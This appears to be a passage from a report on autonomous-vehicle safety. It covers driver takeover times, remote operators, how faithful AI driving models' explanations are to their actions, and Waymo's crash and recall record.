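Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat an emergency exactly, but participants know they are safe and may respond less urgently. They also know the experiment is about takeovers. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers, and each alert came 30 to 60 seconds after the car started driving itself. A commuter might get a first alert 40 minutes into a film, and then no more for weeks. Feeling safe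 probably makes people slower in a simulator and expecting an alert probably makes them faster, so engineers cannot use a single correction to convert simulator times into road times.

Comparisons with real cars also need care. Liang and colleagues used four manufacturers' figures for 1,143 takeovers to calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies. But the drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the difference may have little to do with simulators.

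Some researchers use a "Wizard of Oz" car, which seems to drive itself but has a hidden human driver. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) used one to take eight professional driving assessors into real Dutch traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a live view of the road on a screen. The assessors were free to take their eyes off the road, but they generally kept monitoring the traffic and anticipating what it would do.

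This challenges the assumption that Level 3 drivers will stop paying attention, at least on short trips. But eight experts who had been asked to describe their thoughts aloud are not typical drivers, and a tired commuter could behave quite differently after a month with the system. The experiment also could not measure how well people steer after a takeover, because the wheel was not connected to the car.

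Bazilinskyy and colleagues also summarise other on-road work. Drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. But in one study, their visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal manual driving, so drivers may act long before their attention has recovered.

### York's figures of 20 seconds and 10 minutes

According to York's 2018 paper on critical barriers, a person takes about 20 seconds to regain situation awareness and can monitor a system effectively for about 10 minutes.

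The 20 seconds fits reasonably well with the on-road finding of at least 15 seconds. The two measurements differ, since a driver can look at a lorry without realising that it is about to pull out, and awareness may take longer to recover than gaze. The York figure is not a takeover time. Gold and colleagues' drivers acted within 4 seconds on average, but without first checking everything around them. The York figure must also vary with the situation, because a driver who glances down on an empty road has far less to catch up on than one who wakes up in heavy traffic.

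The takeover experiments give less support for the 10 minutes, because most of them gave participants a task other than monitoring. Older research on vigilance is more relevant. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. The decline in such experiments is gradual, and its speed depends on how rare and how faint the signals are, so the tenth minute is not a threshold. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that people in simulators respond later and swerve more aggressively after a period of automation, and that longer periods seem to make this worse. They add that researchers did not know how far these findings applied to real driving.

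The 10-minute figure is still useful as a rough warning. A Level 2 car relies on a person to watch for hours for something that may happen once a month, and the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 relied on a person in the same way. An assurance case that depends on constant watching needs evidence from sessions as long as those in real use.

### Earlier warnings, monitoring and practice

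One remedy is to warn the driver in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people approached a motorway exit. Some received a single request, and others received information first, then a warning, then a command. The early stage gives drivers time to look around before they have to act, which should improve the situation awareness that Gold and colleagues' drivers lacked. It can also give the reason for the request, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues' assessors wanted to know. But staged warnings work only if the car detects early enough that it will need help, so they can't be used for an obstacle that comes into view 5 seconds ahead.

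A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head can help with some of the drivers who never respond. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports studies that documented drivers sleeping, leaving the driver's seat or driving under the influence. A camera can detect closed eyes or an empty seat long before the car needs the driver, and the car can then sound an alarm or stop somewhere safe. The camera can also help after the alert. In Gaspar and colleagues' data, the time to the first glance at the road and the time to the first hand on the wheel both predicted whether the driver would succeed. A car that gives 10 seconds' warning and detects no response after 3 could start braking with 7 seconds left.

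Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time budget to each driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs in the current traffic, as one of York's trial projects attempted, and add a margin. This should work well for motorway exits and the ends of approved stretches of road. When a hazard appears unexpectedly, its distance fixes the time available, however long the driver needs. The car can gain time only by having slowed down beforehand, or by not driving itself when the driver is too distracted. The prediction would also have to be right for the slowest drivers, for whom researchers have the least data.

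Practice seems to help, since the second takeover in an experiment is about a second faster than the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers would gain more from preparing drivers than from inventing new kinds of alert. However, an improvement within a single session may not last for months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the everyday practice that operators need when it fails. A better Level 3 system makes fewer takeover requests, so its drivers get less practice at responding.

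In most cars, the driver gets control all at once. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. With shared control, the car keeps some influence for a few seconds and softens a violent swerve, much as a safety filter adjusts a robot's commands. This could reduce the harsh accelerations that Gold and colleagues measured. But the car may be handing over control because its sensors are failing. If the driver is swerving round a child the car has not detected, softening the swerve could be fatal. Drivers may also be unsure how much of the steering is theirs. Shared control is therefore easier to justify at a planned exit, where the sensors are still working, than in an emergency.

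### Remote operators

Hospitals, robotaxi companies and drone operators often want one person to look after many machines from a distance. These remote operators probably need more time to take over than drivers in car experiments do. A driver in the seat can feel the car's speed and may already have noticed a nearby lorry, whereas a remote operator may have been looking at a different vehicle and has to understand the scene from a few camera images. The images also arrive late. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour is about 4 metres ahead of where the screen shows it.

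The operator may also be busy. Suppose each robot calls for help once every two hours and each call takes 3 minutes on average. One person with 20 robots receives ten calls an hour and is busy half the time. By the standard formulas for queues, which assume that calls arrive at random and vary in length, half the calls wait, and the average wait over all calls is 3 minutes. If ten people share 200 robots, each person has the same workload, but only about 4% of calls wait, and the average wait drops to just over a second.

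That improvement disappears if the calls come at the same time. If a fire alarm closes the doors throughout a hospital site and all 200 robots call at once, each operator has an hour's work, and the last robot waits about 57 minutes. An experiment with one operator and one well-timed fault would not reveal this delay. To test remote operation properly, researchers have to include bursts of calls, long quiet shifts and poor connections, and record how quickly operators answer and how often they misunderstand the scene.

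Remote operators can avoid some of these problems by not steering. The car stops by itself and the operator answers a question, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked van, while the car's software continues to avoid collisions. A slow answer then delays the journey but does not cause a crash, though a wrong one can still be dangerous, particularly if the operator sees something in the images that the car has missed, or the reverse.

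### Cars that can stop without an answer

The same approach works with a driver on board. Suppose a car at 130 kilometres an hour can see a problem 10 seconds ahead, at a distance of 361 metres. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, it needs

36.1² / (2 × 2) ≈ 326 metres

to stop. A car that can see far enough to give a 10-second warning, the minimum that the international rules for Level 3 cars require, can therefore stop by itself within the same distance, provided that it starts braking within about a second. If it is prepared to brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 163 metres and can wait almost five and a half seconds for the driver first.

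The calculation holds only if the car detects the problem and its brakes work normally. Engineers would also need to show that the car can stop on the hard shoulder or reach another minimal risk condition, and that traffic behind has time to react. Showing this is difficult, but they can test it without predicting whether a particular person is awake.

Level 4 cars work this way, since they must reach a minimal risk condition without help from a driver. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. They also report that at least some of these manufacturers plan to bring the systems back later or move straight to Level 4.

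The hospital could apply the principle with a simple change, by having the robot back into a side bay whenever a junction is blocked, before it calls the porter. The robot would then not block a resuscitation team, and a porter who took ten minutes to arrive would delay only the linen. This depends on the hospital having enough bays and on somebody having checked that the robot can reverse without hitting anyone behind it.

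## Experiments with people and models: what explanations achieve

A porter who finds the robot waiting in its side bay only needs to know that a bed is blocking the junction. An engineer who later asks why the robot noticed the bed so late needs sensor readings and software versions, which would just delay the porter.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

Passengers usually want a reason for a surprising manoeuvre just before or while it happens. A remote operator needs to know what the machine is about to do and what it cannot decide alone. An engineer looking for a fault can spend days on one event, but must find the actual cause. Regulators need to know what mechanism produces the decisions and when it fails, because they can infer little about thousands of decisions from an explanation of one good one. Some laws also require explanations, whatever their value as safety evidence.

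In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend asking all these groups what they need before building the system. They suggest that explanations should contain less detail in an emergency, because reading takes time the person needs to act. People's preferences are an uncertain guide to what works. The paper cites two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people tended to prefer explanations that gave the machine's goal. In one study, those explanations may have been popular only because they were longer and more detailed.

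### Choosing which decisions to explain

A robot that updates its commands ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and nearly all of them are to continue what it was doing. Engineers can set the software to save a detailed record only when the robot leaves its planned route, reaches a speed or force limit, calls for help, or comes within 10 centimetres of its minimum stopping distance. If these events happened 60 times in a shift, an engineer could read every record. Each record should include the few seconds before the event, when the cause probably occurred.

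NVIDIA used similar rules to choose training examples for Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that generates a written reason for each planned path. According to the company's paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chosen moment is usually half a second before the car starts to brake, change lane or move aside. Annotators could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before that moment. Without this rule, an annotator who had watched the whole video might have given a reason that the driver could not have known.

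These rules, like a count of hard braking, can miss a failure to detect someone, because the robot doesn't brake or change route for a person it hasn't detected. NVIDIA's rules do cover some decisions not to act, such as continuing past a pedestrian who seems to want to cross, but only if a person or system has detected the pedestrian. Engineers can add triggers that don't depend on the robot's own detector, such as a bump sensor, a second scanner or a complaint from the ward, and can also save a random sample of ordinary moments. Designers of event recorders, which accident investigators rely on, have to make the same choices.

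### Four ways to explain one braking decision

Suppose a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared as a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

**Feature attribution** divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. Engineers could edit the pedestrian, the van, or both out of the recorded scene and rerun the software. Suppose the braking is 0 with neither present, 3 with only the pedestrian, 1 with only the van, and 6 with both. Adding the pedestrian increases the braking by 3 without the van and by 5 with it, an average of 4. Adding the van increases it by 1 without the pedestrian and by 3 with the pedestrian, an average of 2. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full 6.

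For a camera image, engineers often use a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. Neither method explains why an input mattered. The car may have braked harder because the van hid the pavement, which is a sensible reason, or because vans and pedestrians happened to appear together in its training data.

A **counterfactual** describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the car would have kept going if the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb. People find this easy to understand, and engineers can check it by editing the scene. But many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. The car might also have kept going if the van had been parked further back, so somebody has to choose which one to report.

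**A causal account** traces a decision through the machine's software. For example, the detector reports a person, the prediction software puts the chance that they will step out at 70%, and the planner brakes because that exceeds its 5% limit. To confirm a link, engineers replay the log with one value changed, such as 2% in place of 70%, and see whether the car still brakes. This gives an engineer the most information, but it requires a car with separate software for detection, prediction and planning, because a single network that turns images directly into a path has no labelled values to change.

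**Written reasoning** is a sentence that the model generates, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the road". Anyone can read it without further analysis, but it is another output of the model, so engineers have to test whether it describes what caused the braking.

### Trust and better decisions

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. A voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking") and another group why ("Obstacle ahead"). A third group heard both messages, and a fourth heard nothing.

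Students who heard only how the car was acting ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard why. Among students who did not hear how the car was acting, hearing the reason made no difference. Students who heard a reason also rated the car more highly on a scale that included "helpful" and "reliable".

This is weak evidence that explanations prevent accidents. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions showed a significant effect. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong. Each group also had only 16 students, all aged 27 or younger.

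The timing of an explanation seems to affect trust. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only when people heard them before the car acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, reports similar results from four experiments, two of them on public roads. Advance messages increased drivers' trust and alertness, but too much information overwhelmed them.

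More trust in a machine is an improvement only if the machine deserves it. In Koo and colleagues' simulator, the car braked only in response to hazards, so drivers had no mistaken braking to notice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people trusted wrong outputs, though from an AI system that gave advice rather than a robot. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered law-school admission questions, with advice from a system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations made no better decisions than people who saw only the system's confidence.

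An explanation can even improve decisions on average while making them more dangerous. Suppose a remote operator receives 1,000 proposals from robots, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Correct decisions in all | 770 | 875 |
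| Wrong proposals accepted | 50 | 80 |

The operator makes 105 more correct decisions but also accepts 30 more wrong proposals. The hospital may be worse off if rejecting a right proposal only delays some linen while accepting a wrong one can injure a patient. An experiment therefore has to include wrong proposals and count how many of them people accept, because a questionnaire about trust would make the change look like a success.

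### Convincing saliency maps

An explanation can also mislead people because it doesn't reflect what the model did. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple check for saliency maps. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random values, destroying what it had learned, and compared the maps from before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In another check, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

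Some methods produced maps that changed as they should, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly changed. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector does without any information about the task. For the braking car, such a map might outline the pedestrian even if the network could no longer recognise one.

A map can pass the check and still be unfaithful, because it can depend on the network yet describe it wrongly. Later tests of written reasons use the principle this check established. Researchers change something that should matter and see whether the explanation or the decision changes with it.

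### How NVIDIA measured agreement

Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short reason, and then plans a path for the next 6 seconds. The whole process took 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's test computer, and generating the reason took 70 of those. A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels about 2.5 metres in 70 milliseconds.

Generating reasons seems to improve planning. On difficult scenes, NVIDIA compared the best of six predicted paths with the path the car took. The average error was 0.87 metres for a model trained to generate reasons and 0.99 metres for one trained only on paths. But better driving doesn't show that the reasons are true. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that reasoning can be functional, meaning that it improves the driving, without being faithful. For instance,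 training a model to give reasons might teach it to notice traffic cones, even if the sentence it generates in a particular scene has no effect on the path.

NVIDIA also scored how well the reasons agreed with the paths. Software translated each path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and worked out what the car was supposed to do from the sentence giving the reason. The score was 1 if both the speed and the steering matched, and 0 otherwise, including when the software could not interpret the sentence. A separate AI model graded the quality of the reasons from 0 to 5.

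| Training | Quality of reasons | Agreement with path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating labelled examples | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Added reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Added rewards for good reasons and for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the model's explanations improved but matched its driving less often. An assessor who read the explanations without checking them against the paths would have preferred the less reliable model. The 0.85 also needs some caution, because NVIDIA appears to have measured agreement using the same rule it rewarded in training, and the figures come from a small version of the model.

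Even perfect agreement between a model's stated reason and its path would not show that the reason caused the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and that the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. The survey therefore calls for tests that intervene on the reasoning.

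### What happens when researchers change the reasons

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They edited the reason a model had generated for a scene, then had the model plan a new path from the edited reason and the same images. Some edits changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Because any change of wording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

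For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. It moved the end point by 2.1 metres, which is enough to put a car partly in the next lane, although Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. Deleting the reason altogether made no more difference than rewording it, so the model seemed to depend little on having a true reason, even though a false one could move it off course.

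Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. On average across the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had about 3%.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the paths. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. The reasons were usually accurate about direction even though their meaning had little effect on the path, possibly because both followed the driving instruction the model received, such as "turn left".

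Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the Alpamayo models often describe a nudge, in which the car moves briefly around an obstacle and then returns to its position. Measuring where the path ends can miss the nudge and pick up a bend in the road instead. The results for Alpamayo-R1 are also not comparable with NVIDIA's 0.85, because Manalu and colleagues tested a version without the reward-based training.

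In a different test, the researchers edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped lorry, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the reasons depend on what is in view. But the new paths did not always match the new reasons.

### Seeing an object and knowing its effect

A model can correctly describe an object that had nothing to do with its decision. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a junction. A green light allows it to proceed, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car has no effect. The researchers put 7,285 questions about such differences to 13 models. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing, and four did worse than guessing.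 Some of the low scores may be partly due to answers that the marking software could not interpret and counted as wrong.

Models that answered well did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between the proportion of correct answers and path error was −0.1, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene and found that its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues' averages, from a set of 349 driving events, are better evidence, and they suggest that reasons have some influence on the path, but only a limited one.

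Training may strengthen the link between a model's reasons and the path it plans. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasons in 200 scenes before and after training with rewards. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a second model to score whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the other steps and the path, and used that score as a reward. They report faithfulness 4% higher than with an existing method of aligning reasons and actions, and a response to rare, artificially altered scenes 1.6 times as strong.

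Their score measures consistency, which they acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could generate a consistent account of the scene and still compute its path without using that account.

### Building explanations into the robot

Luckcuck and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by giving the high-level decisions to a program that engineers can read. In the design they propose for robots in hazardous places such as nuclear stores, this program is a belief-desire-intention agent. It stores facts about the world (beliefs), long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions), and chooses among plans that engineers wrote in advance. The robot may use neural networks for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

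All the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains the agent and a separate explainer. Components may exchange messages directly to avoid delays, as long as the Central Executive receives a copy. The explainer records what the sensors reported, which belief resulted and which plan that belief triggered.

Suppose a rover on its way to waypoint B goes to waypoint C instead, and its operator asks why. The explainer finds and reports the rule against collisions and the stored belief that an obstacle was on the route to B. It can add the camera image so the operator can check whether the obstacle was real.

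An inspector can also ask about something that has not happened, such as why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then reports that X is closer to a drum of radioactive waste than the rules allow. Engineers could ask many such questions in simulation before they connect the software to a robot. With some agent languages, they can also cover far more than a list of questions by running a model checker on the decision program, as Benjumea and colleagues did for Safe-ROS.

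An explanation from this design describes the actual rule and belief behind a decision, if the explainer reads the records correctly. It doesn't explain where the belief came from. If a neural network mistook a reflection for an obstacle, the explanation "there is an obstacle ahead" would give the rover's actual reason for turning, even though there was no obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they wrote the paper, so they gave worked examples but did not measure whether operators or inspectors would make better decisions with it.

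### Explanations as safety evidence

Supporters can argue that explanations reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. If the braking car responded mainly to parked vans, it would still pass every test as long as each test scene with a pedestrian also contained a van. An attribution that showed that the van contributed most to the decision to brake would prompt engineers to test the car with a pedestrian on an empty street. Explanations also help engineers learn from rare events, because the cause of one near miss may reveal a fault that would take months to show up in accident rates.

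The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not rely on explanations of opaque models when making high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the model in every case, she pointed out, nobody would need the model. Otherwise, the explanation misrepresents the model in some cases, and the user may not know which. She recommends using models that people can understand directly.

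Her advice suits the decision to stop. When a Simplex system switches to its backup controller, engineers can record the exact condition that triggered the switch, and they can verify that condition in advance. The advice is harder to follow when recognising pedestrians in camera images, because simple rules don't perform as well as large networks. Engineers have to rely on tests there, and explanations can help them decide what to test.

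NVIDIA suggests that written reasons could also support safety checks while the car is driving. A monitor could compare each reason with the planned path and slow the car if they disagree. With agreement at 0.85 and one explained decision every ten seconds, the monitor would slow the car 54 times an hour. It would also miss some of the worst errors. For example, if the model fails to detect a child, generates "road clear, continue" and continues, the monitor would not slow the car because the reason matches the path.

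To use written reasons in an assurance case, engineers would need to know how often those reasons are right. They could treat each reason as a prediction and test it. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, the car should no longer brake when engineers edit the pedestrian out of the images and rerun the software. By the formula used earlier for road deaths, if about 300 randomly chosen decisions all passed this check, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the reasons would fail it. The result would apply only to that version of the software and to similar scenes, and it would not show how often the car fails to detect pedestrians.

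The same method would help explain why the hospital robot braked centimetres from a patient on crutches. Engineers could replay its log and fill in the half-second in which the detector lost the patient against a bright window. If the robot brakes in good time in the replay, the gap in detection explains the late braking. They would still have to test the detector with many people in front of many bright windows to find out how often it loses someone this way.

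## Records of systems in public service

Learning how often patients get hurt requires records of ordinary service, because even a thorough test of the hospital robot's detector would not show it. Robotaxis have the most complete records, because American operators must report crashes to the federal government and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

### Waymo's crash record to June 2026

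Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). On its safety page, Waymo compares the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026 with human driving in the same places.

| Outcome | Crashes involving Waymo cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
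|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, both of which Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider.

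Waymo's analysts calculate the human crash rate from police records and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven, raise the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Counting vehicles gives a higher rate than counting crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with a baseline that counts crashes would make the fleet seem nearly twice as dangerous as it is, because the fleet's own count includes every one of its cars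 that crashes.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human figure would drop from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles with nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections instead of the 404 that human drivers would have had, and injured pedestrians in 7 crashes instead of 93. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, and a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

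### An independent count and its critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. A crash counted if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if the only uncertainty is chance variation in the 64 crashes.

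Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept.

The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo's weighting by district also contributes to a human benchmark for San Francisco 2.7 times as high as the one for Los Angeles. The weighting is reasonable, because dense districts have more crashes, but a city's percentage depends heavily on it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco would still be 73% below the Los Angeles benchmark.

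Some critics argue, according to Infobae, that comparing new cars full of sensors with a population that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because traffic data do not record how many miles they drive.

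Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different criticism. According to Infobae, he argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Several of the episodes below support his argument, since they hardly affected the crash rates. However, a large raw count of incidents can exaggerate the danger. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but for years the reporting rule covered almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

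### Whether the mileage settles deaths

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to detect a significant difference in injury crashes and airbag deployments. It has probably driven enough for the combined category of serious injury or death too, although that result rests on three crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference in them.

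*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would mean 3.6 deaths over Waymo's distance. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, found one death in the federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit him and drove off. Even if this were the only death in Waymo's whole record, a fleet with the national death rate would have about a 12% chance of one death or none over the same distance. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so the fair rate for city streets may be lower, which would weaken the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

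Waymo's total is very close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were required, but a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 435 million in 2027 if there were no more deaths, though those miles would come from many versions of the software.

### Why other operators are hard to compare

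The IIHS researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, some of them in cars with a human supervisor on board. Neither company's crash rate is known, because operators must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Zoox's 10 crashes would be worse than the human rate of 4.06 per million miles if its cars had driven 2 million miles, but far better if they had driven 20 million.

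*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types for every operator that files federal reports (ADS stands for automated driving system). This comparison needs no mileage, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash, and the shares could easily mislead. For example, rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. Waymo's cars have them only about half as often as human drivers would, but their share is higher because other types of crash fell even further.

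IIHS's president, David Harkey, concludes that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. To compare companies, a regulator would need at least each company's driverless miles by city and month.

### The school-bus recall

Overall crash rates also change slowly after a bad update. If one release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million of Waymo's 271 million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to about 81.5%. Waymo has a sound statistical reason for pooling all its releases, since dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group, but pooling makes a bad release hard to detect.

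A fault of this kind appeared in autumn 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces it to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predict the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to register itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. Testing the new prediction software by itself might never have exposed the fault, because it arose from the combination of new and old code.

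Waymo sent the release to most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had a fix by 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that it had already updated. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up even in a complete count of crashes.

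The evidence that the fix worked is much less detailed than the account of the cause. Waymo wrote that it deployed the fix after "successful validation" but did not describe the tests or give any results. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, though some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, which was rolled out from 5 to 17 November.

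That excuse does not apply to later violations. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that in one of them, on 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

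Waymo's spokesperson told The Independent that performance had improved materially and that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers. The crash figure does not measure behaviour around school buses. To compare that, an assessor would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for all other drivers. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of these, but its cars are also a small share of Austin's traffic.

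A long enough period without citations after a fix can be evidence that the fix worked. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, about one every four days. If the cars continued to meet as many buses, 13 days without a citation would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. It would take about 127 days to conclude that it had fallen by 90%. School holidays don't count towards either period, because there are no school buses to pass.

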